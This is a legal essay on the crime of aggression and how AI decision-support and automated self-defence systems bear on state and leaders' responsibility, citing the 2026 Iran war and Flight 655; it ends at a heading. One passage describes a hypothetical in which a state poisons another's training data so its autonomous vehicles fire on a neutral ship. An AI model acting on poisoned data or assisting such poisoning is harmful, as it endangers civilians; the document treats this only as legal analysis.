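# Legal responsibility for aggression when AI systems shape leaders' decisions to use force

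## The crime of aggression and the ways AI enters a decision to use force

The crime of aggression is the offence a national leader commits by taking a state into a seriously unlawful war. The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague can prosecute it, along with genocide, crimes against humanity and war crimes, and it is the only one of these that concerns the decision to go to war. Leaders have always made that decision on advice from others, including spies, generals and foreign allies. Artificial intelligence (AI) now helps produce some of that advice. If a war is found to be unlawful, a prosecutor or a public inquiry will have to work out what the software contributed and whether that changes who is responsible for the war.

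### Starting a war and fighting one

Separate bodies of law govern the decision to use armed force and the conduct of the fighting. *Jus ad bellum*, the law on going to war, covers the decision, which lawyers call the resort to force. Most of this law is in the United Nations Charter. Article 2(4) forbids states to use force against one another, Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack, and the Security Council can authorise force. Customary law adds that force in self-defence must be necessary and proportionate. International humanitarian law applies once fighting has begun and binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. It protects civilians and prisoners, and serious violations of it are war crimes. An army can therefore fight an illegal war without committing war crimes, or commit them while fighting in lawful self-defence.

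The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 raises questions of both *jus ad bellum* and international humanitarian law. The *jus ad bellum* dispute is about whether the attack was justified. Washington said it attacked to curb "direct threats" from Iran, but the legal experts in AFP's *Trump's Iran war violates international law, experts say* (2026) thought the dangers it cited did not justify war. On the first day, a strike hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) puts the dead at 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and cites press reports that blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Whether anyone committed a war crime in Minab is a question for international humanitarian law, and it would be the same question if the war had been lawful.

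The law also separates a state from the people who run it. Under the rules of state responsibility, a state that breaks international law is liable and owes reparation for the damage. The International Court of Justice held in 2005 that Uganda had violated the ban on force in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and in 2022 it set the compensation for Uganda's conduct there at 325 million dollars. The court decides disputes between states and has no power over individuals, so it could not punish any Ugandan leader. Criminal guilt attaches to a person, and a prosecutor has to prove what that person did and knew. An AI system's error can therefore have different legal consequences for the state and its leader. The state may have to pay for a war it began by mistake, while the leader who ordered the war in good faith avoids criminal liability. The state's standard of care, meaning how much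 effort it owed to get the facts right first, is in dispute.

### Article 8 bis, part by part

The crime of aggression originated in the Nuremberg trial, where the Allies prosecuted Germany's leaders for "crimes against peace". In 1946 the judges called starting a war of aggression "the supreme international crime". Kreß (2026) recounts in *80 Years After Nuremberg's Foundational Moment* that the Kellogg-Briand Pact had banned aggressive war in 1928 without making it a crime, and that Stalin was not charged for his own invasions because the Soviet Union was one of the states judging the defendants. The ICC's founding treaty, the Rome Statute of 1998, listed aggression as a crime but left it undefined until 2010, when the member states adopted Article 8 bis at a conference in Kampala, Uganda.

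The article makes it a crime for a leader to plan, prepare, initiate or execute an act of aggression that, by its character, gravity and scale, is a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter. A prosecutor must prove five things.

The crime requires an act of aggression by a state. Article 8 bis defines this as armed force used against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. Its list of such acts, taken from a 1974 UN General Assembly resolution, covers invasion, occupation and annexation; bombardment; a blockade of ports or coasts; an attack on another state's armed forces; keeping troops in a host country in breach of the terms it agreed to; letting another state use one's territory to attack a third; and sending armed bands whose violence is as grave as the other acts. These acts count whether or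 not anyone declared war. A missile battery or drone that fires without a human order at that moment could carry out some of them, particularly bombardment and attacks on foreign forces, within seconds.

The violation must also be manifest. According to *Definition of the crime of aggression*, an online guide to the article, only the most serious illegal uses of force can come before the court, and lawful self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council are excluded. A brief exchange of fire across a border may put the state in breach of the Charter without making anyone criminally liable.

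Only a leader can be guilty of the crime of aggression. Under what lawyers call the leadership requirement, the accused must have been "in a position effectively to exercise control over or to direct" the state's political or military action. Presidents and prime ministers who command the armed forces easily meet this requirement. An analyst who misread a satellite image, or an engineer whose software produced the error, normally will not, though people disagree about exactly whom the requirement covers.

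The leader must have taken part in the planning, preparation, initiation or execution of the act, and any of these is enough. Planning can start long before the first shot, so a prosecutor may examine advice that arrived months earlier. Article 8 bis concerns the leader's own conduct. Command responsibility is a separate doctrine, in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, that makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates whom they effectively control.

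The prosecutor must also prove the mental element, meaning intent and knowledge. The wording adopted at Kampala does not address it, so the general rule in Article 30 of the Rome Statute applies, together with a supplementary text, the Elements of Crimes. Under the Elements, the accused must have been aware of the facts that made the force inconsistent with the Charter, but need not have worked out the legal consequences. AI advice complicates the mental element more than any other part of the crime. A leader who sincerely believed a false warning of attack can plead mistake of fact, which excuses only if the false belief removes the mental element. The case of a leader who suspected that the warning was unreliable and went ahead anyway is harder to classify. That state of mind is recklessness, or awareness of a serious risk, which is less than knowledge.

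### Decision support and automated self-defence

In *Computer says, "war"*, the political scientists Erskine and Miller (2026) describe two ways AI can enter a decision to use force. A state can use decision-support systems, which give people assessments, forecasts or recommendations and leave the choice to them. Or it can adopt automated self-defence, authorising a system in advance to respond with force to a perceived attack, without a human decision at that moment.

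Decision support is the older of the two and by far the more ordinary. Armed forces have used such software for decades. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. It follows fixed rules and always returns the same answer to the same input. Systems built on machine learning extract statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and it is often hard to see how they reach their outputs. At the strategic level, their uses include early warning, simulation and comparing possible courses of action. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang caution that the word "support" assumes the software strengthens human judgment, when it sometimes weakens it.

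Erskine and Miller mention two kinds of automated self-defence: automatic replies to cyber attacks, and volatile encounters between autonomous underwater or aerial vehicles that escalate without anyone intending it. In these cases, people make the decision earlier, when they set the conditions under which the system may act. A prosecutor would have to ask whether the people who set those conditions, perhaps years before the attack, had planned or prepared an act of aggression. If none of them had, and no one decided anything on the day of the attack, the case may leave what writers on the subject call a responsibility gap, meaning harm done through an AI system for which no person fairly bears responsibility.

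Governments have said the most about automation in relation to nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that the decision to use them should stay under human control, and Britain, France and the United States had made a similar pledge in 2022. Erskine and Miller find that governments have overlooked AI's role in other decisions to use force. The US-led political declaration on military AI of 2023, which 51 countries signed, dealt with weapons systems and international humanitarian law. A "Blueprint for Action" that 61 states supported in Seoul in 2024 also mentioned the UN Charter and the danger that AI might lower the threshold of conflict, but it is not binding. The existing Charter and Article 8 bis therefore govern any part AI plays in starting a war.

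### One forecast, from sensor to head of government

Suppose an intelligence service is worried about a neighbouring state, and satellites, radars and other sensors detect weapons fire and heavy traffic on the roads to the border. The engineers Assaad and Williams (2026), in *Technology and tactics*, describe a hypothetical system that could process such data, drawing on the Cuban missile crisis and the Petrov incident, a Soviet false alarm in 1983. One group of models, trained on examples that people labelled, flags departures from the peacetime pattern. Other models, working without labels, look for anomalies in intelligence reports, news stories and transcripts of communications. Their combined output is a threat analysis, which goes to the decision maker and to a further group of models that propose strategies, partly on the basis of data that people collected and labelled for civilian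 purposes. Suppose the analysis gives a 70 per cent chance of attack within two weeks.

An analyst has to turn that figure into a judgment that a busy reader can use, and AI may help with this too. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), described the AI "coworkers" that the agency is planning. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," he said, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), but it would help draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's professional standards. One program would then be putting another program's number into words. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough, may lead an analyst who is short of time to accept both the number and the wording.

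The draft is then one of several competing assessments. The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller think different ones will probably run different AI systems. A leader could receive contradictory assessments or a single text that averages them. By this point many people have contributed to the forecast, which makes it hard to hold any one of them responsible for it (the many-hands problem).

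The final stage, when advice reaches the leader, is better documented, because reporters have reconstructed how President Trump decided on war with Iran. *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (The Irish Times, 2026) draws on interviews for a book about his presidency. On 11 February the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, presented the case for a joint attack in the White House Situation Room. American analysts worked overnight on his claims and split them into four: killing Iran's supreme leader, crippling its power to threaten its neighbours, a popular uprising, and a change of regime. They judged the first two achievable and the others detached from reality. Senior intelligence officials briefed the president's inner circle the next day. When the president came in, the CIA director, John Ratcliffe, called the regime-change scenarios "farcical". Trump answered that regime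 change would be "their problem", and he remained interested in the first two aims.

None of those steps depended on a computer, but an AI forecast would have to go through them too. A careful four-part assessment shrank overnight to one adjective and a reaction to it. A 70 per cent estimate would probably lose its error range, and any warning about its civilian training data, well before it reached the president. Trump also seems to have discounted warnings himself. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the joint chiefs of staff, would warn about one difficulty of the operation and then remark separately that the United States had plenty of precision bombs, and Trump seems to have thought that the remark cancelled the warning.

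All four parts of the overnight assessment concerned whether an attack would work. They did not address whether Iran was about to attack anyone, which is the sort of fact a claim of self-defence depends on. AI can produce either kind of forecast. World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* quotes a forecast, apparently by Anthropic's AI model Claude, that gives four outcomes for an Iran war: 10 to 15 per cent for a rapid political collapse, 40 to 50 for a prolonged regional war, 35 to 45 for a stalemate that hardens the regime, and next to nothing for a deal with factions of the Revolutionary Guards. A leader who had this forecast would know a good deal about the war's likely consequences, but it would hardly help a court decide whether the leader believed the country was under threat.

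### What the public record shows by late 2026

AI is well established in intelligence work. Ellis said that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) said the report was written without human involvement, a stronger claim than the words Defense One attributed to Ellis. It also reported that the CIA and Britain's MI6 were already using AI in 2024. Pfaff's *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), published in the US intelligence community's own journal, observes that language models can summarise and form hypotheses, and that they increasingly perform tasks that only people used to do.

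AI is less advanced in strategic warning, at least from what is publicly known. Erskine and Miller cite reported tests of systems meant to predict an adversary's attacks, one by the consultancy Rhombus Power and another by contractors who worked with US special forces on predicting Taliban attacks. The main American platform for planning is the Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists its functions as fusing intelligence, tracking objects, estimating collateral damage, and creating, modelling and ranking courses of action. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon had brought in AI companies to speed up its war planning, beginning with Anthropic in 2024.

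Writing in January 2026, Assaad and Williams knew of no case in which AI decision support had informed a decision to begin using force, except indirectly through the collection and analysis of intelligence. Two episodes can be used to test that statement.

The earlier case is Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2026) reports that Mosaic, another Palantir platform, flagged an apparent surge of enriched uranium at Iranian sites between 6 and 12 June. Mosaic assessed that Iran might be weeks from producing several nuclear weapons, and this "reportedly formed the basis" of Israel's intelligence case. The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) passed a resolution on Iran's non-compliance on 12 June, and Israel struck the next day. If the story is right, this is the closest case on record to a war that began on a machine's assessment. The evidence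 is thin, though. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has flatly denied that his inspectors follow the conclusions of an AI platform. According to Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), an automated summary of his UN press conference, he said that AI helps the agency sort its information and that people inspect and draw the conclusions. His denial does not cover what Israel's own services relied on.

The evidence of AI use is firmer for the war of February 2026, but it mostly concerns the military's preparations. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude for intelligence assessments, target identification and battle simulations during the strikes, hours after Trump had told federal agencies to stop using it. The Soufan Center (2026), relying on the same newspaper, places this work in the lead-up to the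 attack. The timing matters because only work done beforehand could have influenced the decision. Even so, several of Trump's advisers said he had in effect made up his mind weeks earlier, and no published account shows him weighing a model's output.

It is harder to judge whether AI influenced the choice of day. The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic's Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026) links Claude to the timing of the strike in its headline. According to the reports it relays, the attack was moved from night to daylight because of word that Iran's leaders would be gathering in Tehran, and the CIA supplied the intelligence on the supreme leader's position. If software helped to produce that intelligence, it influenced when the war began but not whether it began.

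O'Neill (2026), in *Iran, Trump, and the Misapplied Label of Intelligence Failure*, argues that the intelligence analysis was sound and that the president's decision-making failed at each stage. If that is right, the Iran case shows that a leader can receive a good forecast and still go ahead with a bad war.

Much more is known about AI's role in choosing targets. Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons to use on them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Choices of targets and weapons are about how to fight, and they came after the decision to fight. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that the targeting systems do not address whether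 more and faster strikes bring strategic success. Public argument tends to blur the decision to fight with decisions about how to fight. On 24 November 2026 Iran's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council that AI was "an instrument of aggression" in both wars. He was referring to the means of attack, not claiming that an AI forecast had persuaded anyone to launch the wars.

The line between deciding to go to war and fighting it is less clear in practice than in law, because the same software can be used for both. A simulation on Maven that helps a general pick targets in March could have helped a president believe in January that the war would be short. An investigator would need to know which outputs existed before the order to use force and who saw them.

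In published decisions, no court has yet ruled on how AI advice affects a charge of aggression. Aggression cases of any kind are rare. International tribunals last convicted leaders of starting a war in the trials after the Second World War, and the ICC, which has had jurisdiction over the crime since July 2018, has yet to try anyone for it. A court facing the question will have to work from the definition adopted in 2010 and precedents from the 1940s.

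## Whether force based on a machine's mistake is an act of aggression

A court trying a leader for aggression has to begin with the state's conduct. *The crime of aggression and public international law*, a dissertation, points out that the state's own act is part of the definition of the leader's crime. A prosecutor has to show that the state used armed force, that the UN Charter did not allow it, and that the violation was manifest. If any of these is not proved, the case fails, whatever the leader knew or wanted. An AI system's error seldom makes it hard to say whether the state used force. The other two requirements are harder to assess, because states have never settled the legal consequences when a state defends itself against an attack that was not happening.

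### Whether the state used force

If a president orders an air strike because a decision-support system gave a false warning, the state has used force, since people gave the order and carried it out. The question is harder for automated self-defence. States act only through human beings, and Boutin argues in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* that a state is responsible for a breach involving AI only if some human act or omission helped to cause it. An officer who nominally supervises a system that works too fast to follow may have done nothing that qualifies. Other lawyers see no difficulty, because armed forces are organs of the state and whatever they do in their official role is an act of the state, with or without AI.

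Boutin reaches much the same result less directly. She argues that investigators can always trace harm done with AI back to earlier human choices, such as a decision to deploy a system without checking that it was reliable. The difference matters to a prosecutor because the relevant conduct may then be a deployment decision made several years before the missile launch.

Some hostile acts by machines fall short of force. The US Navy's 2022 handbook on the law of naval operations does not count warning shots as a use of force, and few lawyers would apply the term to corrupting the data that another state uses to train its weapons. The threshold for self-defence is higher. In its Nicaragua judgment of 1986, the International Court of Justice held that a use of force amounts to an armed attack only if its scale and effects are serious, a distinction that the United States does not accept. On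 the court's view, a state hit by one minor automated strike may have a claim against the state that fired but no right to fire back.

### An armed attack that never happened

The right of self-defence in Article 51 arises "if an armed attack occurs". Suppose an early-warning system reports incoming missiles and the state bombs the reported launch sites, but it then emerges that no missiles were launched. On a strict reading, which lawyers call strict liability, the state has broken the Charter, however good its reasons, because no armed attack occurred.

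Much in the law of state responsibility favours the strict reading. Boutin describes that responsibility as objective, meaning it normally requires no intent or fault. In a 2003 case about American attacks on Iranian oil platforms, the International Court of Justice called the requirement that defensive force be necessary "strict and objective" and left states no discretion over it. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, thinks that relying on opaque AI systems is hard to reconcile with that test. However, the court was ruling on necessity, and its words do not settle how the law treats a state that sincerely misread the facts.

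The rival view is that an honest and reasonable mistake excuses the state. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic tentatively accepts a "limited, honest and objectively reasonable form of mistake of fact" for defensive reactions on the spot. He takes the restriction to on-the-spot reactions from the *Caroline* affair. In 1837 British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying rebels in Canada, and the US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, replied that self-defence requires a necessity that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert restatement of the international law on cyber operations, also relies on reasonableness, judged on the information the state had at the time. On this approach, a state whose mistake was negligent or reckless remains liable.

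If an AI system reports a false radar track that leaves two minutes to react, the mistake could fall within Milanovic's limit. A mistaken forecast of an attack within two weeks could not, because leaders would have time to question the forecast and call the other government.

Under strict liability, the state that acts on a false alarm bears the risk of the mistake, whereas if a reasonable mistake is a defence, the state it attacks bears that risk. The type of defence also affects how the attacked state may respond. Vidmar (2015), in *The Use of Force and Defences in the Law of State Responsibility*, begins from the justifications and excuses that various legal systems have developed as defences. A justification makes an act lawful, while an excuse leaves it wrongful but spares the actor the blame. If mistaken self-defence were justified, a state that shot back at the bombers would be resisting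 lawful force. If it is only excused, the state may defend itself. "Excuse" seems the better description, since the people being bombed have done nothing to lose their protection.

### What states said about Iran Air Flight 655

The best-known evidence of what governments think about force used by mistake comes from the shooting down of an airliner on 3 July 1988. The American cruiser *Vincennes*, in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq war, had been fighting Iranian small boats that morning. Its crew mistook the approaching airliner for an F-14 fighter and fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on board. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of Legal Issues*, inquiries by the US Navy and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, attributed the shooting to a reasonable mistake. No AI in the modern sense was involved, but the case is comparable because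 the crew of a technically advanced ship had a false picture of a threat and minutes to decide.

Iran's foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, argued for a strict reading of the right to self-defence in a speech on 14 July, printed in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Eighteenth Meeting* (1988). He said that only a state that has suffered an armed attack may use force to defend itself, so firing first at a suspected threat breaches Article 2(4). He called the shooting a typical example of aggression under the UN definition of 1974. He did not believe that it was an accident, but said that even if it was, the blame shifted from the officers in the Gulf to the leaders who had given them such broad authority to fire. Critics could make the same argument against a government that sets overly broad firing conditions for an automated system.

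The United States claimed self-defence. According to Milanovic, it suggested that a mistake about whether an attack was under way might carry no legal responsibility, and Britain, France, Italy, West Germany, Japan, Argentina and Brazil seemed to agree. The next day's speeches, recorded in the UN Security Council's *Provisional Verbatim Record of the Two Thousand Eight Hundred and Nineteenth Meeting* (1988), give that reading only modest support. The British delegate defended the right of naval forces in the Gulf to protect themselves and said he would wait for the investigations. The Italian delegate spoke of a "tragic error", but added that a warship had destroyed an airliner with no hostile intent, which raised "disquieting questions as to the limits of modern technologies". The French delegate declined to pass judgment before an inquiry. None of the three said that a reasonable mistake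 makes force lawful. They were allies of the United States speaking twelve days after the deaths, so their restraint is weak evidence of a legal rule.

Other governments were blunter. The Soviet delegate asked how anyone could call it self-defence to destroy a passenger aircraft thousands of kilometres from the defender's borders. China spoke of America's "unshirkable responsibility", and Yugoslavia said the shooting violated international law.

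In its eventual text, summarised in *Security Council expresses 'deep distress' at downing of Iranian civilian plane*, the Council welcomed ICAO's inquiry and did not condemn the United States. Seven years earlier it had unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor, according to the Lieber Institute's *Israel’s Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, although Israel had claimed anticipatory self-defence. The Council may have treated the two cases differently because governments forgive an honest misidentification but not a deliberate preventive strike, but the United States' power to veto a condemnation may also explain the difference.

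The United States paid compensation for shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 and expressed regret but never formally apologised, according to The National Interest's *Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 and Iran Air Flight 655*. It offered the money *ex gratia*, without accepting that it owed anything. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice and complained that the United States was still calling the shooting self-defence. The two governments settled in 1996, so the court never ruled on the point. In January 2020 Iranian forces made a similar error and shot down a Ukrainian airliner with 176 people on board. Regojo Montero lists mistaken shootings going back to Bulgaria's destruction of an El Al aircraft in 1955, and writes that lawyers have often neglected the question they raise.

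The uncertainty therefore predates AI. *Military artificial intelligence and the principle of distinction* similarly argues that it is difficult to hold a state responsible for mistaken attacks on civilians in wartime because the law is unclear about mistakes, not because of the software.

### Flawed, poisoned and competing systems

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor who has served as a White House lawyer, has done the most detailed work on how the standard of care applies to AI. Her test is whether the state acted both in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way, meaning that its officials really believed the facts they acted on and that a careful state in the same position would have believed them too.

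For a system that can start using force by itself, Deeks thinks a reasonable state would train it on enough good data and test it both in development and in realistic conditions, considering that it may meet other states' autonomous systems. The state would also limit the system to necessary and proportionate force and review the weapon's legality before use. Deeks adds checks that she expects to be more controversial. The state should demand very high confidence in the system's performance, have its own hackers attack it, and run it against an opposing system, its own or an ally's, before declaring it fit for use. If governments reply that no reasonable state would do so much, she proposes a higher standard, "abundance of caution", that would require these checks. She borrows the idea from fields in which states regulate a hazard before the science is certain.

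Deeks tests these standards on three imagined accidents, all involving armed uncrewed underwater vehicles that a state keeps at sea to fire back if it is attacked.

In the case of the flawed system, State A's vehicles classify two of State B's warships as an imminent threat and sink them. The ships were exercising their right of innocent passage through A's territorial sea. The military had put the vehicles through its standard tests. The cause might be poor training data, oversensitive settings or a misread test result, and the developers may never find it. Under strict liability, A has plainly broken the Charter. Under Deeks's test it may not have, if its precautions were reasonable and the machine's error was equivalent to an honest and reasonable human mistake. She presumes the result would be the same if the AI had only advised a person who gave the order. With the extra checks added,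 A would probably fail the test, because hostile testing and a high confidence threshold should have exposed the fault.

In the case of the poisoned system, State B corrupts the data on which State A trains its autonomous vehicles. The vehicles mistake a cruise ship with 1,000 passengers from neutral State C for a warship about to attack, and fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on C's territory. A's responsibility depends largely on when B poisoned the data. If B did so before A's weapons review, A is probably responsible, because reasonable security should have kept the intruder out and reasonable tests should have revealed the damage. If B did so after the testing, A could argue that it had met the standard of care. It could also plead *force majeure*, a defence available when an irresistible force or unforeseen event prevents a state from meeting an obligation. The defence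 fails if the state helped to bring the event about or accepted the risk of it, and some lawyers would say that anyone who deploys autonomous weapons accepts the risk of hacking.

If B could foresee that the vehicles would fire on others, Deeks thinks there is a stronger argument that B caused the unlawful force against C. If it could not, B has probably only interfered unlawfully in A's affairs. Prosecuting B's leaders would also be difficult because the list of acts in Article 8 bis does not mention causing one state's weapons to fire on another. C must decide whether to use force against A in response. If it believes A's explanation, it should conclude that force is unnecessary, so Deeks wants A to contact C at once and perhaps share its forensic records.

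In Deeks's example of competing systems, two states have never tested their vehicles against each other. Just outside A's territorial sea, A's vehicles approach B's and probe them with sonar, which B's vehicles jam. A's vehicles treat the jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. B's vehicles, built to defend themselves against anything that shoots towards them, sink A's with missiles. Neither state designed its vehicles to do anything plainly unlawful, but Deeks faults A for treating jamming as a reason to shoot and for failing to provide a milder warning first. B's response is harder to judge, because shots in international waters do look hostile but no human life was at stake. She suggests that both states might have pleaded *force majeure* in 2015, when such an encounter would have been extremely unusual. Because so many of these vehicles are now in use, she thinks the better view is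 that both states acted unreasonably in failing to foresee it.

No state has adopted the extra checks or the higher standard, and Deeks acknowledges that there is little practice or scholarship to draw on. A court could use her test if it accepted that a reasonable mistake excuses the use of force, but whether it should accept that is still an open question.

### Whether careless states would escape

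A negligent state is liable under Deeks's test, but its negligence may be hard to prove, because the state that fired holds the training data, test results and logs and can classify them all. After Flight 655 was shot down, for example, the navy that fired the missiles ran one of the two inquiries that found the mistake reasonable. Yet according to The National Interest, other American ships nearby had not identified the airliner as hostile, and it was climbing when the crew believed it was coming in to attack. The standard of reasonableness is also open to influence. While only a few states own such systems, their practice will do much to define what a reasonable state does. Those states can also more easily call an error unforeseeable when even the developers cannot explain it.

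Deeks's main reply is to put the burden of proof on the state that used force. That state would have to show that it trained and deployed the system reasonably, and it would lose if it refused to open its files. This is a good answer where there is a tribunal to hear the case. But international law has no agreed approach to burdens and standards of proof, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if both states have consented.

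Another possible reply is that the attacking state may still owe compensation. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, drafted the standard articles on state responsibility, and Article 27 leaves open a claim for material loss even when some circumstance excuses the act. A state that proved its mistake was reasonable could still have to pay for the sunken ships. Lawyers dispute how far this goes, but it would make the objection much weaker, because the victim would no longer bear the cost of another state's software error.

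Strict liability goes furthest, because it holds a state responsible however careful it was. Some scholars have proposed it for serious violations of international humanitarian law, though states have not adopted it. On the resort to force, *The Downing of Flight PS752* (RMLNLU Law Review, 2021) relies on the Dogger Bank incident of 1904, when Russian warships fired on British trawlers that they took for Japanese torpedo boats. A commission of inquiry held that the firing was unjustifiable, even though it found no military negligence by the Russian commander. The incident is a precedent for responsibility without fault, but it predates the Charter by four decades, and the commissioners were not interpreting a treaty right of self-defence.

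The objection that strict liability might make a state hesitate to respond to a real missile attack seems overstated if the only consequence of a mistake is paying damages. A government that believes missiles will hit its cities within minutes will not hold back for fear of paying damages later. Calling the mistake aggression is the bigger danger, because a state told that it has suffered an unprovoked act of aggression may feel entitled to go to war in response. Deeks hopes that a rough consensus in advance on how the law treats AI mistakes would make victims' reactions more predictable and keep accidents from escalating. A rule that made the state pay for its error without accusing it of aggression would fit that aim, and would leave the severity of the charge to the later question of whether the violation was manifest.

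### Whether a forecast can show that an attack is imminent

A false report of missiles in the air is a mistake about the present, but much of the information that decision-support systems give leaders will be about the future. Force based on a forecast may be unlawful even if the forecast is right.

Lawyers disagree about whether a state may strike before an armed attack has begun. Many accept anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, but force against an attack that is merely possible has no basis in Article 51 or in general state practice. Roscini argues that, if the doctrine is accepted, "imminent" should be read strictly, so that the attack must be unavoidable and so close that there is no time to try anything except force. Force must also be necessary, which means the state must reasonably expect negotiation, sanctions or cyber defences to fail, though it need not have tried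 them first. That expectation is harder to justify the longer the time before the predicted attack.

A 70 per cent forecast of attack within two weeks leaves a 30 per cent chance that no attack will come, so the attack is far from unavoidable, and there may be up to two weeks for diplomacy. Roscini argues that even a bare 90 per cent forecast would not be enough, and that the system's output would at least have to include the grounds for it. A general can question an analyst who reports that tanks have moved and soldiers' leave has been cancelled, but when nobody can interpret the model behind a forecast, a leader has no way to test the number, and neither does a court reviewing the decision later.

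The figure itself may also be unreliable. Models learn from past cases, and states have launched relatively few armed attacks since 1945, in circumstances so varied that one may not help predict the next. Because attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate system may produce many false alarms. Roscini adds that adversaries can feed a system false signals, for instance by disguising the source of a cyber operation. Renic (2026) argues in *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom* that comparisons between wars may be irrelevant to predicting victory, because "success" means such different things in different wars.

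Some writers suggest that if AI can detect a coming attack earlier than people can, the law should let states act earlier. Roscini considers a case in which a system predicts, from a head of state's psychology, record and weapons, that he will eventually attack his neighbour. On this argument, the neighbour might remove him now and spare the civilians who would die in the war. Roscini objects that the argument treats probability as certainty. Unlike chess, a crisis between states has no fixed set of players or moves. Even if the system could predict a distant attack with certainty, the neighbour would still have to show that only force could prevent it.

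The same difficulty affects claims that a state must act before its last opportunity passes. The Palantir assessment that reportedly preceded Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 concerned what Iran could build. Even if accurate, it did not show that Iran had decided to attack, let alone that an attack was under way. A leader who relies on such an assessment is mainly claiming that the law permits force on those facts. A rule excusing reasonable mistakes of fact would not help, because the force could be unlawful even if the assessment was correct.

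AI can nevertheless strengthen a genuine case of self-defence. It can combine evidence of an attack faster than human staff, simulate how an adversary would respond to measures short of force, and estimate whether an attack that has stopped will resume. Roscini compares this last use to the software that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. He also notes that a state must judge necessity on all the information reasonably available to it, so better tools raise the level of diligence the law expects. A government that bombs despite its own system's forecast that sanctions would probably work will find it much harder to argue that force was necessary.

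### When the violation is manifest

If a court finds that the force was unlawful, either because it adopts strict liability or because the state was careless, the state's leaders are exposed to a charge of aggression only if the violation was also manifest. The Elements of Crimes describe "manifest" as an objective qualification, so the test does not depend on a leader's private opinion of the war's legality. The understandings that states adopted with Article 8 bis at Kampala direct a court to consider all the circumstances, including the consequences, and rule out finding a violation manifest because of its character, gravity or scale alone.

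A reasonable mistake bears mainly on the character of the act. States added the threshold partly to keep debatable uses of force out of the criminal courts, and the lawfulness of honest but mistaken self-defence is debatable. The Charter's text suggests that it is unlawful, much scholarship takes the opposite view, and the international court that might have resolved the question in the 1990s never reached it. A state that fired because careful people, using a well-tested system, believed that missiles were on the way was trying to use the right that Article 51 preserves, so it has not flouted the Charter in the way that an invader does.

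Nepal's delegate came close to this position in 1988, though he was not making a legal argument. He told the UN Security Council that the growing perception of mistaken identity had helped in "limiting the gravity" of the shooting, if not the grief. He added that Nepal would have preferred an unqualified apology and full compensation. On that approach, the state pays full compensation, and the mistake counts in judging how serious the wrong was.

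The scale of these incidents also often weighs against calling them aggression. In one of Deeks's examples, competing vehicles destroy some unmanned equipment, and in another, a flawed system sinks two warships in a single episode. These are grave events, especially for the crews, but a brief automated exchange that stops when people intervene is far smaller than the invasions and occupations listed in Article 8 bis.

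If "manifest" is an objective test, a court could apply it with hindsight, when it is plain that no attack occurred. The threshold would then exclude almost no mistaken uses of force. This reading also fits badly with the instruction to consider all the circumstances, which surely include what the state could have known. A harder case is a careful state that receives a false alarm and responds by destroying another country's air force and several of its cities. The character of the violation may be doubtful, but its gravity and scale are overwhelming, and the Kampala wording does not clearly prevent a court from relying on those two together. Proportionality would also be in issue, since even a real attack does not justify unlimited force. No court has applied the test, so a leader in that position could not be sure that the mistake would keep the case out of court.

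A state can rely on a mistake only until it discovers the error. Force used in self-defence must be necessary throughout the operation, not only at the start, so a state that learns on the second day that the alarm was false must stop. If it keeps bombing for a month because the campaign is going well, it is no longer acting on a mistake, and the later bombing is much easier to call a manifest violation of the UN Charter than the first strikes.

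The more careless a state was, the weaker the argument becomes. A state that skipped one round of testing has a weaker claim that its mistake was reasonable, though its violation may still be too brief or too small to count as manifest. A state that deployed a system it had been told was unreliable can hardly argue that the legality of its conduct was open to honest debate. Its leader's personal belief is considered separately, under the mental element. If a government receives five assessments, four of which indicate no threat, and circulates only the fifth, it has not been misled by a machine.

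## Who can be charged

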